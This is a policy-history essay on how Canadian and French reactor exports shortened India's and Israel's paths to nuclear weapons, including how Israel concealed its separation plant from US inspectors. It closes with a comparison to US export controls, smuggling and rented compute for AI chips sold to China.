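| January 1964 | Three American scientists | About 11 hours | Research was the present intention |
| 30 January 1965 | Staebler, Clyde McClelland and Floyd Culler | About 10½ hours | No weapons programme likely soon |
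| 2 April 1966 | A team of three | Nearly 11 hours | No evidence of weapons work |
| April 1967 | An American team | Part of a wider tour | No separation plant |

In 1961 the Israeli hosts said that design changes might roughly double the reactor's power. Staebler and Croach thought such a margin was understandable, but American intelligence was more suspicious. A national estimate later that year predicted that Israel could make enough plutonium for one or two crude weapons a year by 1965–66 if it had a large enough separation plant, and mentioned that a smaller pilot plant was already under construction.

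The second visit was hardly an inspection, since the two scientists had come to see the small American reactor and their hosts invited them to Dimona on the way back from an excursion to the Dead Sea. Yuval Ne'eman, the Israeli physicist who arranged it, later called it a trick to relieve American pressure. In 1963 Kennedy demanded two visits a year and wrote to Levi Eshkol, Ben-Gurion's successor, that the American commitment to Israel "could be seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about its nuclear work. Eshkol accepted "periodic visits", which in practice meant about one a year.

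Brown (1965), an Atomic Energy Commission official, forwarded the January 1965 report to a congressional committee. It describes a project in trouble. The fuel workshop was on standby, the uranium metal plant was closing, and Pratt, the director, complained about his budget and talked of having to shut down the reactor. The inspectors saw no separation plant but estimated that Israel could build a small one inside an existing building within about two years. They recommended returning at least once a year.

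The 1966 team tried to account for all the uranium at Dimona by checking the records, counting some of the fuel and looking for the blue glow that highly radioactive fuel gives off under water. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) lists 40.96 tonnes received and 40.98 tonnes found. The team also inspected a room once intended for a pilot separation plant, which held stored air filters, and concluded that the room was too small for any serious work.

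The accounting was careful but covered only the uranium that Israel had declared. It left out the Argentine yellowcake, which would have filled the reactor about ten times. The team realised that Israel could run undeclared uranium through the reactor between visits, and that the inspectors would not notice as long as the official records showed little activity. According to those records, from March 1965 to March 1966 the reactor had produced less than 8 percent of what it could have made at its declared power. The team thought it possible but unlikely that Israel had deceived them.

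### Were the reactor records true?

The records matter for dating Israel's first plutonium. They show an average burn-up of 433 megawatt-days per tonne by the end of March 1966. For a core of about 8.4 tonnes, that implies the reactor had produced about 3.5 kg of plutonium since it started, less than a bomb's worth. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, who assume steady operation at 39 megawatts from 1964, estimate about 20 kg by the end of 1965.

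The year of near-idleness is hard to believe, because Israel had a strong motive to invent it and assembled its first devices a year later. The inspectors' information about 1964 is more credible. Pratt's staff said that the reactor had begun a three-month acceptance run at 26 megawatts on 7 December 1964. France's contract required this test, and the roughly 40 foreigners still at the site could have contradicted a false date. If the date is right, Dimona was probably not making plutonium at its full rate for most of 1964.

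A start in December 1964 would reduce the estimated plutonium total at the end of 1966 from 31 kg to about 21 kg at 39 megawatts, or to 14 kg at 26 megawatts. Either amount is still enough for two devices, so the later start tightens Israel's timetable but does not rule out the devices of 1967.

### How Israel hid the plant

Israel built false walls around the lifts to its underground separation plant, according to the history website Bunk and Seymour Hersh's 1991 book *The Samson Option*. Staff spent weeks preparing the site before each visit.

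Israel also controlled the visitors' time. The Americans wanted two days for the 1965 visit, and Eshkol allowed one, a Saturday, when few people were working. The visitors had asked to start on Friday, but their escort said too many staff would be there. The Israelis banned cameras and discouraged the visitors from staying into the evening. They also ruled questions about foreign uranium "outside the scope of this visit".

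Eshkol had tried to postpone the visit until after the election of November 1965, which would have left Dimona uninspected for about two years. American agencies called his reason a flimsy pretext. They calculated that Israel could use the gap to make 6 to 12 kg of plutonium and build a separation plant. Israeli documents show that Eshkol told colleagues he feared the Americans would discover the plant and expose him as a liar.

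American officials also wrongly assumed that Israel had not yet decided to build a separation plant and would need about two years to build one, so annual visits would catch the work in progress. The plant had been part of the project from the beginning. By the 1965 visit it was almost complete, and an inspector looking for new construction above ground had little chance of finding it.

A few Americans were more suspicious. Robert Webber, the embassy's science attaché, was convinced that Israel was seeking nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met Israeli leaders in January 1965 and told the embassy he was nearly certain a weapons project had begun, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020). Other officials speculated that the project was a bluff to frighten the Arab states, or that American pressure had already spoiled it.

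In February 1967 Israeli sources told the embassy that Israel had finished or was about to finish a separation plant at Dimona, and that it could assemble a weapon in six to eight weeks. Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, doubted the timetable but thought some of the claims plausible and wanted the next inspectors to investigate. It is unclear whether anyone told them. After visiting in late April, they reported "no irradiated fuel reprocessing plant in existence or under construction" at Dimona. Israel assembled its first devices about a month later.

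The visits ended in 1969. That year President Nixon and Golda Meir, by then Israel's prime minister, secretly agreed that the United States would tolerate Israel's nuclear status as long as Israel did not reveal it.

### The reaction to India's test

India's test in May 1974 was public, so its suppliers had to respond. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it permanently in 1976. Seven supplier countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Canada, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on export rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published guidelines that closed the gap India had used by requiring buyers to promise explicitly not to use supplied items in any nuclear explosive device. The guidelines also required safeguards on supplied items and urged restraint in selling separation plants.

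The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further by making most American nuclear exports to countries without recognised nuclear weapons depend on safeguards at all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. A country with an uninspected plant like Trombay's could therefore not buy an American reactor. The law also applied to India's existing supplies, and after a long dispute France replaced the United States in the early 1980s as the supplier of enriched uranium for the Tarapur power station.

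### Why cutting off supplies changed so little

None of this stopped CIRUS from producing plutonium. Canada could refuse to send fuel and equipment, but India already made its own fuel, had its own heavy-water plant and had built the separation plant itself. At the production rates that the International Panel on Fissile Materials uses, CIRUS made about 135 to 215 kg of plutonium after the test, roughly 70 percent of its total output.

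Dimona had also become hard to stop by the time the Americans were inspecting it. Israel already had the heavy water, and it could buy uranium elsewhere when France held back deliveries. The United States could still threaten to cut off aid, arms or protection, which had more effect on governments that relied heavily on American support. Taiwan closed its Canadian-supplied reactor under American pressure in 1988. Successive presidents were unwilling to push Israel that far. Eisenhower's officials considered withholding economic aid, but apparently never did.

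Suppliers also undermined one another. According to the Wilson Center, the Soviet Union had tried to talk India out of testing, but did not criticise it afterwards and replaced some of what Canada had stopped sending. Moscow still insisted on safeguards, and India accepted them for the second Rajasthan power reactor because it needed Soviet heavy water. India did not need Soviet heavy water for CIRUS, so it had no reason to let inspectors in there.

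The cut-offs did hurt India's electricity programme. Battle writes that India lost much of the foreign technical help its civilian nuclear work had relied on. Canada had agreed to the second Rajasthan reactor in 1966 but left before it was finished, and the reactor did not enter commercial service until 1981. A shortage of heavy water, made worse by problems at India's own plants, caused part of the delay, so it is difficult to say how many years the loss of Canadian help added. The power programme was much more vulnerable than CIRUS because it needed large new reactors, hundreds of tonnes of heavy water and equipment that Indian industry was still learning to make.

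The prospect of these losses may also have delayed the test. In February 1972 the State Department said India might put off a test for several years, partly because it knew that testing would jeopardise foreign assistance. India tested about two years later, so this risk was not enough to prevent a test.

### What happened to the reactors

CIRUS closed because of an agreement that gave India more nuclear trade. In 2005 the United States offered to resume civilian nuclear cooperation, and the following year India promised to shut the reactor down in 2010 as part of a plan to separate its civilian and military facilities. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on trade with countries that lack full safeguards. India closed CIRUS at the end of 2010, more than fifty years after the reactor started, without ever opening it to IAEA inspection. By then India had another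 reactor, Dhruva, to make plutonium.

By most outside accounts, the Dimona reactor is still in use more than sixty years after it first went critical. In September 2025 the Associated Press published satellite images showing intensive construction there. Some of the experts it consulted thought Israel was most likely building a new heavy-water reactor, perhaps to replace the old one, while others suggested a plant for assembling warheads. The images were not enough to determine which, and Israel did not comment.

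## How many years the imported plants saved

Canada's reactor probably gave India its first bomb's worth of plutonium about four years early, but it did little to bring forward the 1974 test. French help probably gave Israel its plutonium and its first devices four to eight years early. These estimates depend on how long the two countries would have taken to build the same plants themselves, and the few comparable home-built reactors took six to twelve years.

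### Where the time went

| Interval | India | Israel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement to criticality | April 1956 to July 1960: 4 years 2 months | October 1957 to the end of 1963: about 6 years 3 months |
| Criticality to first separated plutonium | July 1960 to August 1965: 5 years 1 month | End of 1963 to late 1965: about 2 years |
| First separated plutonium to device | August 1965 to May 1974: 8 years 9 months | Late 1965 to May 1967: about 1½ years |
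| Whole programme | 18 years | 9 years 8 months |

After their reactors first went critical, Israel took about three and a half years to assemble its first devices, and India took almost fourteen to explode one. Much of India's delay was political.

A country's first separated plutonium may amount to only a few hundred grams, so the date it was produced is a poor measure of progress towards a bomb. India made its first plutonium metal in 1965 but didn't have enough for a device until about 1969, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, which doesn't document the date. Israel needed 10 to 18 kg for its devices of May 1967, so it probably had enough for its first bomb by late 1966. The estimates of years saved start from the 1969 and 1966 dates.

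### Reactors built at home

Three reactors show how long a country might take without a foreign builder. India built Dhruva at Trombay, Pakistan built a heavy-water reactor at Khushab, and North Korea built a graphite-moderated reactor at Yongbyon. The Pakistani and North Korean dates are approximate because they are estimates by outside governments and analysts.

| Reactor | Builder | Heat output | Start | Criticality | Years taken |
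| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIRUS | Canada and India | 40 MW | 1956 | 1960 | 4 |
| Dimona | France and Israel | 26 to 40 MW | 1957 | End of 1963 | 6 |
| Yongbyon | North Korea | 20 to 25 MW | About 1980 | 1985 or 1986 | About 6 |
| Dhruva | India | 100 MW | About 1975 | August 1985 | 10 |
| Khushab | Pakistan | 40 to 50 MW | About 1986 | 1998 | About 12 |

The count of years starts at the agreement for imported reactors and at the start of construction for home-built ones. This makes the home-built reactors look quicker to complete than they were, because it leaves out the time their engineers had already spent on design.

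Dhruva is the natural comparison for CIRUS, since the same organisation built it on the same site. According to the Department of Atomic Energy, Indian engineers designed, built and commissioned it, and imported only a few components that Indian industry could not make well enough. Physicists tested arrangements of Dhruva's fuel in Zerlina, India's very low-power heavy-water reactor, from 1974 to 1978.

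Much of the decade went into learning to make the reactor's parts. The stainless-steel reactor vessel was over 7 metres high and weighed about 30 tonnes. It shrank and warped as the department's workshops welded it, so they had to change the order of the welds to make the distortions cancel out. Indian suppliers had no zirconium-alloy tubes wide enough for the channels that carry neutrons out to experiments, so engineers rolled plates, set up a new cold-rolling facility in Hyderabad and welded the plates into tubes. The refuelling machine weighed over 300 tonnes and had to line up with each fuel channel to within a quarter of a millimetre.

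Dhruva also had trouble after it started. Its fuel vibrated, about four tonnes of heavy water overflowed from the core, and the reactor did not reach full power until 1988. In all, it took about thirteen years to reach full power, compared with seven for CIRUS.

This comparison could overstate or understate the years saved. Dhruva was two and a half times as powerful as CIRUS and used more demanding materials, so a copy of CIRUS should have been quicker to build. But Dhruva's builders had run CIRUS for years and had changed the design because of leaks they had seen there, and India had none of that experience in 1956.

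Khushab is closer to CIRUS in size and type. Pakistan had a Canadian-supplied power station and could make heavy-water reactor fuel, but it built Khushab under export controls that did not exist in the 1950s. Once finished, the reactor also reportedly had to wait for heavy water. Pakistan was in less of a hurry than India would have been, because it already had enriched uranium for bombs.

Yongbyon is the best evidence that a poor country can build a plutonium-producing reactor quickly. The North Koreans followed a type of British reactor whose design Britain had published, and they used graphite, so they did not have to find heavy water. They also had engineers trained in the Soviet Union and had run a Soviet research reactor since the 1960s. India had no comparable group of engineers in 1956, and Israel had no research reactor until 1960.

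### The estimates

Suppose that India and Israel had each begun building their own reactor in the month they signed for an imported one, and that construction took six years, as at Yongbyon, ten, as at Dhruva, or twelve, as at Khushab. Suppose also that each country could still buy heavy water, and that its separation plant could start work two years after the reactor, as at Dimona.

The last assumption is how long the separation plant would take to produce a bomb's worth of plutonium. Trombay took about five years from its first radioactive fuel, and Dimona took about one year from its trial runs. India would have had the same plant in any case, so its estimate uses five years. Israel would have had to build its own, which might have worked as well as the French one or as badly as India's.

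| Time to build the reactor | India: first bomb's worth | Years CIRUS saved | Israel, with a good plant | Years French help saved | Israel, with a plant like India's | Years French help saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | 1969 | 0 | Late 1966 | 0 | Late 1970 | 4 |
| 10 years | 1973 | 4 | Late 1970 | 4 | Late 1974 | 8 |
| 12 years | 1975 | 6 | Late 1972 | 6 | Late 1976 | 10 |

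The ten-year row is probably the most realistic for both countries. Six years would have been very fast for countries with so little experience, and Khushab's twelve years include delays that India and Israel might not have faced.

The estimate of how many years India saved depends on the five years allowed for the Trombay plant. The plant's staff could find many of its faults only by running radioactive fuel through it, so a late reactor would have delayed the repairs. If the staff had needed half as long, India would have had its first bomb's worth of plutonium in about 1971 in the ten-year case, and CIRUS would have saved two years instead of four.

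### What India could have done instead

France was India's most likely alternative supplier. It had already agreed to develop a reactor with India, and it sold Israel a heavy-water reactor eighteen months after India signed with Canada. Finkelstein told Cohen that France had been the most irresponsible country on nonproliferation apart from Canada, which had sold India a heavy-water reactor. If India had signed with France in October 1957 and the reactor had been built at Dimona's pace, it would have started at the end of 1963. India would then have had enough plutonium for its first bomb in about 1970 or 1971, so on these assumptions Canada's offer saved only one or two years.

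India could also have given the job to the team that built Apsara. They finished that reactor about a year after settling the design, though they worked from British drawings and the pool leaked. By early 1961 Indian engineers had built Zerlina, which had a heavy-water tank more than 4 metres high and up to 80 rods of natural uranium. But Zerlina's maximum power was 100 watts, and CIRUS produced 400,000 times as much. Zerlina hardly warmed its fuel, so its builders never had to deal with cooling, corrosion or failed cladding, which held up CIRUS for three years.

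The Apsara team might have needed six to eight years to build and start up a copy of a proven foreign reactor. India would then have had plutonium at most two years later than it did by buying CIRUS. But the team would have needed detailed drawings, and those of the Canadian reactor belonged to the company that wanted to sell it. Published papers would have helped, as they did with the separation plant, though the engineers would have had to work out more themselves than with drawings.

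Without American heavy water, the reactor would have been delayed only if India had built it very quickly. The plant at Nangal could have supplied enough to fill it in about 1964, so a reactor built in six years would have started up two years late, while one built in ten years would not have been delayed.

### Plutonium and the bomb

The imported plants most likely brought India's first explosion forward by zero to two years, less than the time they saved on plutonium. Without them, India would still have had enough plutonium for a device in 1973 in the ten-year case, before its 1974 test. In the twelve-year case, the test might have slipped by a year or two.

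The imported plants saved India more time if its weapon designers needed results from PURNIMA, the experimental reactor of 1972. India had separated enough plutonium for PURNIMA only about three years after it had enough for one device, so in that case a delay of four or six years in the plutonium would have delayed the test by nearly as much. Israel assembled its devices without any publicly known reactor of this kind, so PURNIMA was probably useful but not necessary.

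CIRUS may also have influenced the decision to build a device. Bhabha could tell Shastri in 1964 that a bomb was eighteen months away because the reactor was running and the separation plant had opened. Without them, India's leaders would have been debating a project they had no visible way to complete. But a home-built reactor would have come with no peaceful-use pledge and no supplier to answer to.

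Israel used its plutonium almost at once, so getting plutonium sooner meant getting the bomb sooner by nearly as many years. Even a year's delay would probably have left it without a device in the crisis of May 1967. With an eight-year delay, Israel would still have been trying to make plutonium in 1969, when Nixon accepted its nuclear status, and in 1974, when India's test led suppliers to tighten their rules. Israel might then have found American pressure harder to resist.

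### How much the French plant was worth

Israel would have had more trouble than India finding another seller. It had no other prospective supplier for a separation plant, and with an American reactor it would have had to remove the fuel without inspectors noticing.

If France had sold only the reactor, Israel would have had to build the separation plant itself. At India's pace, that would have delayed Israel's first bomb's worth of plutonium by about four years. The French plant opened no sooner than a home-built one might have, but it seems to have worked better. If Israel's devices of 1967 existed, the French plant must have separated at least 10 kg of plutonium in its first eighteen months, more than India's plant could separate in its first five years.

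Israel probably could not have done everything on its own by 1970. In 1957 it had about two million people and a small group of nuclear scientists, who would have had to design a reactor and a separation plant at the same time and in secret. The estimates of eight or ten years saved are therefore more plausible than the estimate of zero.

### Buyers who got no bomb

India and Israel both succeeded, so they may make imports look more useful than they usually are. Taiwan bought a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor of the same family as CIRUS from Canada in 1969, and it started in 1973, a little faster than CIRUS had. Taiwan also had some French help with plutonium separation from 1975. The reactor ran for fifteen years before closing in 1988. If it operated at the rate the International Panel on Fissile Materials assumes for CIRUS, it made 66 to 107 kg of plutonium, enough for at least eleven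 early bombs.

The United States stopped Taiwan from completing a bomb. American officials made it give up its separation work in the 1970s and close the reactor in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with information about the programme. Taiwan depended on the United States for protection and for its nuclear power stations.

A supplier can refuse the reactor a buyer wants and sell it a different one, as France did with Iraq. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a natural-uranium, graphite-moderated reactor like those that made plutonium at Marcoule. Finkelstein recalled in his interview with Cohen that Jacques Chirac, then prime minister, agreed without consulting anybody. The state electricity company warned the president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who cancelled the reactor. France then looked for something equally expensive and persuaded a reluctant Iraq to accept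 a pool-type research reactor.

Finkelstein thought Iraq could still have made plutonium by putting natural uranium in the pool around the core, although French technicians would have been there to notice for the first few years. The reactor was an obvious target for Iraq's enemies, and Israel bombed it in 1981. Over the next decade, Iraq spent many billions of dollars trying to enrich uranium by several methods, but it still had no bomb by 1991.

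Pakistan's cancelled French separation plant contributed little or nothing to its first bombs, which used enriched uranium. If Pakistan had relied only on plutonium, the cancellation might have delayed its first bombs by many years. The Khushab reactor did not start until 1998, the year Pakistan first tested its weapons. Finkelstein called the French sale "crazy" and said that American anger about it led France to set up an export committee chaired by the president.

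In all three countries, political decisions mattered more than the quality of the imports. An imported plant saves time only if the country can keep it running and its government wants the bomb and can withstand pressure.

### Assistance in the statistics

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to see whether those that received "sensitive nuclear assistance" were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted help with designing or building weapons, large amounts of weapon-grade material, and help with enrichment or separation plants. He did not count reactors. He included a case only if he had at least two sources for it.

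Kroenig used a hazard model to estimate how sensitive assistance changes the chance that a country without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. He controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries with other states, protection by a nuclear-armed ally, type of government and openness to trade. Sensitive assistance raised the yearly chance by 711 percent, to about eight times the chance without it. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 percent.

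Suppliers choose whom to help, so recipients may differ from other countries in ways that also make them more likely to build bombs. Kroenig tried to correct for this by pairing recipients with similar countries that had received no assistance, which gave an even larger effect of about 1,200 percent. But matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers have measured. France helped Israel partly because Israel was determined to have a nuclear option, and the data include no measure of that determination.

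The result also depends on very few countries. Of the twelve that received sensitive assistance, only China, Israel and Pakistan acquired weapons by 2000. Kroenig found that the effect was no longer statistically significant if he removed any two of the three. The standard errors he published imply that the true effect could be from about 2 to 28 times the normal chance. He also presents Egypt as a country that failed because suppliers refused to help it, yet his own list includes French help with plutonium separation in 1980.

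He codes Israel as assisted because of the French separation plant and, he says, a French weapon design. Israel would count as assisted even without the design. He also says that Israeli observers attended French nuclear tests, though Finkelstein doubted that any were at the first test in the Sahara. He codes India as unassisted because CIRUS was a reactor and Trombay's separation plant was mostly Indian.

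Kroenig tested reactor sales separately. Countries that had received foreign help with a reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and the difference was statistically significant in some versions of the model. He suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might explain this, since members accept inspection in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. That explanation cannot apply to CIRUS or Dimona, which Canada and France agreed to supply more than ten years before the treaty entered into force.

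Fuhrmann (2009) reached the opposite conclusion about reactors in *Spreading Temptation*. He found that civilian cooperation, including research reactors and the training of scientists, makes countries more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons. His companion study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, uses data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Kroenig and three others responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

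Fuhrmann's measure rises with each agreement a country signs, while Kroenig's records only whether a country ever had help with a reactor. A country with many agreements has probably invested heavily in nuclear technology, and may have sought them because it already wanted the option of building a bomb. India fits Fuhrmann's pattern well, since Bhabha dealt with several foreign partners at once.

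Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries generating nuclear electricity or building reactors for it were not significantly more likely than other countries to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries with weapons programmes, those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that power programmes make weapons technically easier to build. But power programmes also attract scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and give suppliers something valuable to withhold.

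This helps explain why Taiwan gave in. It also fits India, where Canada's withdrawal hurt the power stations while CIRUS kept making plutonium. Israel had no nuclear power programme, so suppliers could not threaten its electricity supply. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, makes a related objection, that the assistance studies obscure how nuclear supply has strengthened efforts to prevent the spread of weapons.

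None of these studies measures years saved. Kroenig's 338 percent cannot be read as a measure of delay, because a programme that took Israel ten years with French help would then have taken more than forty without it. The histories of Yongbyon and Dhruva make that implausible. The figure is large partly because many unassisted countries never finished, so it reflects whether a country gets the bomb more than how soon.

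### Help that slows a programme

Some researchers think foreign help can slow a programme. Montgomery, in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, counts at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002 and argues that they had limited success. Drawings and machines do not include what their designers learned by practice. Buyers may also lack the materials, industry or management that the designers took for granted, and the countries that most want help are often the least able to use it.

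His main example is A. Q. Khan, who took plans for uranium-enriching centrifuges from the European company Urenco to Pakistan. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. It was a long centrifuge made of several joined sections, which can shake itself apart at certain speeds as it accelerates. Pakistan dropped its own plans for a simpler, shorter machine and had to change the rest of its enrichment programme. The physicist R. Scott Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to develop its centrifuge, while home-built programmes for the simpler type took an average of two.

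CIRUS and Dimona avoided most of these problems because the suppliers provided expertise along with the equipment. Indian operators trained on the Canadian reactor that CIRUS was based on, and hundreds of French engineers worked in Israel. The effect Montgomery describes still appeared at CIRUS, on a small scale. Its designers had to replace the Canadian river-water cooling system with a closed loop, and this caused faults the Canadians had not seen before. Montgomery's argument therefore supports the estimates for India and Israel, but it also gives reason not to expect other buyers to save as much time.

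In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), which Montgomery cites, Jacques Hymans attributes much of the difference to management. In his view, programmes do better when leaders let scientists work as professionals, and political interference can ruin a well-funded one. Iraq's ten years of failed enrichment work fit this view, although the war with Iran and the 1991 bombing also hindered it.

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that foreign help has become much less important. He studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with few people and little equipment, and that access to technology had stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

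Kemp's two-year average covers the development of a centrifuge. A country would still need to build and run large numbers of them to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, so the figure cannot be compared directly with the time it takes to build a reactor. But if Kemp is right, India and Israel got their reactors at about the time when imports helped most. No simple centrifuge was available to them in the mid-1950s, and a natural-uranium reactor was the most practical route to a bomb. By the time Pakistan started its Khushab reactor, it had already made its first bombs another way.

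## How imported AI chips compare with imported reactors

Imported AI chips can give a follower a head start, as imported reactors did for India and Israel, but the follower has to continue importing chips to keep it. CIRUS and Dimona each made one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year for decades, and the amount needed for a first bomb stayed the same. The compute that goes into a leading AI model has grown several times over each year, so a stock of chips that matches the leaders' today falls far short within two years.

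China is the best-documented buyer of imported AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's leading AI chips, and since 2022 the United States has used export rules to limit which ones Chinese firms can get.

### What Chinese firms could buy

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, introduced its main controls on AI chips in October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia then adapted its products to fall just below the limits. Nvidia first slowed the link through which chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Developers split a large model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slower link leaves chips idle. The Chinese developer DeepSeek still used one of these chips, the H800, for its language model.

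BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by limiting both a chip's total processing performance, a score that combines speed and numerical precision, and its performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast memory. It was better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training a new one.

| Date | American rule | Best Nvidia AI chip Chinese firms could legally buy |
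| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licence needed for the A100 and H100 | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Licence needed for the A800 and H800 | H20 |
| Spring 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Weaker chips |
| Summer 2025 | H20 sales allowed, for 15 percent of the proceeds | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200 |

Beijing also restricted purchases. After Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the chip. In September 2025, the regulator effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

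### The H200 licences

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 as about six times as powerful as the H20.

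The formal rule followed in January. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse such sales. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers each application individually if the exporter certifies that the sale will not delay American orders. Shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that banned organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

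India's government gave the peaceful-use pledge for CIRUS, while under the H200 rule most of the promises come from the exporter. BIS can check those promises by any method it thinks appropriate, but the Congressional Research Service reported in 2025 that the bureau had already struggled to inspect licensed buyers in China.

Nvidia sold few H200 chips to China at first. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that the company had not yet sold any, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, told a House committee there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

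*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200 chips were delivered to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips but required most of them to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Two other unnamed people said that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

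The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that sales of all licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Going by CNA's prices, a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in late 2025, or less than $40,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for about 65,000 chips, roughly a ninth of the reported stockpile. Earlier sales cannot make up much of the difference if exports were still minimal in July. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

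On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China, without explaining why. Three days later Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, spoke of "a paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Prices suggest Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October dealers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. Washington does not seem to have been the main obstacle by then. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

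Beijing's own restrictions therefore probably kept more H200s out of China in 2026 than American restrictions did. China gave up compute in the short term to protect its chipmakers. India did not face that choice over CIRUS, because it had no reactor industry to protect.

### Smuggled chips

Some banned chips get into China anyway. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the smuggling. If the middle estimate is right, smugglers probably brought in more chips that year than were in the H200 deliveries that CNA's source described.

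Market prices also suggest a steady trade in smuggled chips. Sellers in mainland China were offering servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed the company to sell there, for more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million). India and Israel had to smuggle heavy water and uranium by the tonne, whereas an eight-chip server weighs little more than 100 kilograms and looks like other computer equipment.

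In 2024, the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that buys large numbers of Nvidia chips, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The investigation is part of a wider one into foreign companies suspected of diverting chips to China, but it does not establish that Megaspeed did so.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. The researchers could look for these patterns because the models are open-weight, meaning that the developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model. The patterns may identify the type of chip but not where it was. A Chinese firm could have used Blackwell chips in a Malaysian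 data centre without smuggling anything.

### Rented compute

For several years, renting computing capacity looked like a legal way around the chip controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that providing such capacity fell outside its rules because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. An October 2023 rule restricted exports of AI chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes partly to data centres built to serve customers in China.

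Under a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to supply AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. The same limit covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. According to the National Law Review article, 758 of Nvidia's H200 chips would exceed the limit, as would 223 of its more powerful B300 Blackwell chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

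Those 758 chips could not train a leading model in a useful time. An H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run gets 40 percent of that speed, 758 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a figure American regulators used in January 2025 to define the most advanced models. A Chinese firm could rent just under the limit from each of several data centres, but it could not link the chips for one large run without exceeding the limit.

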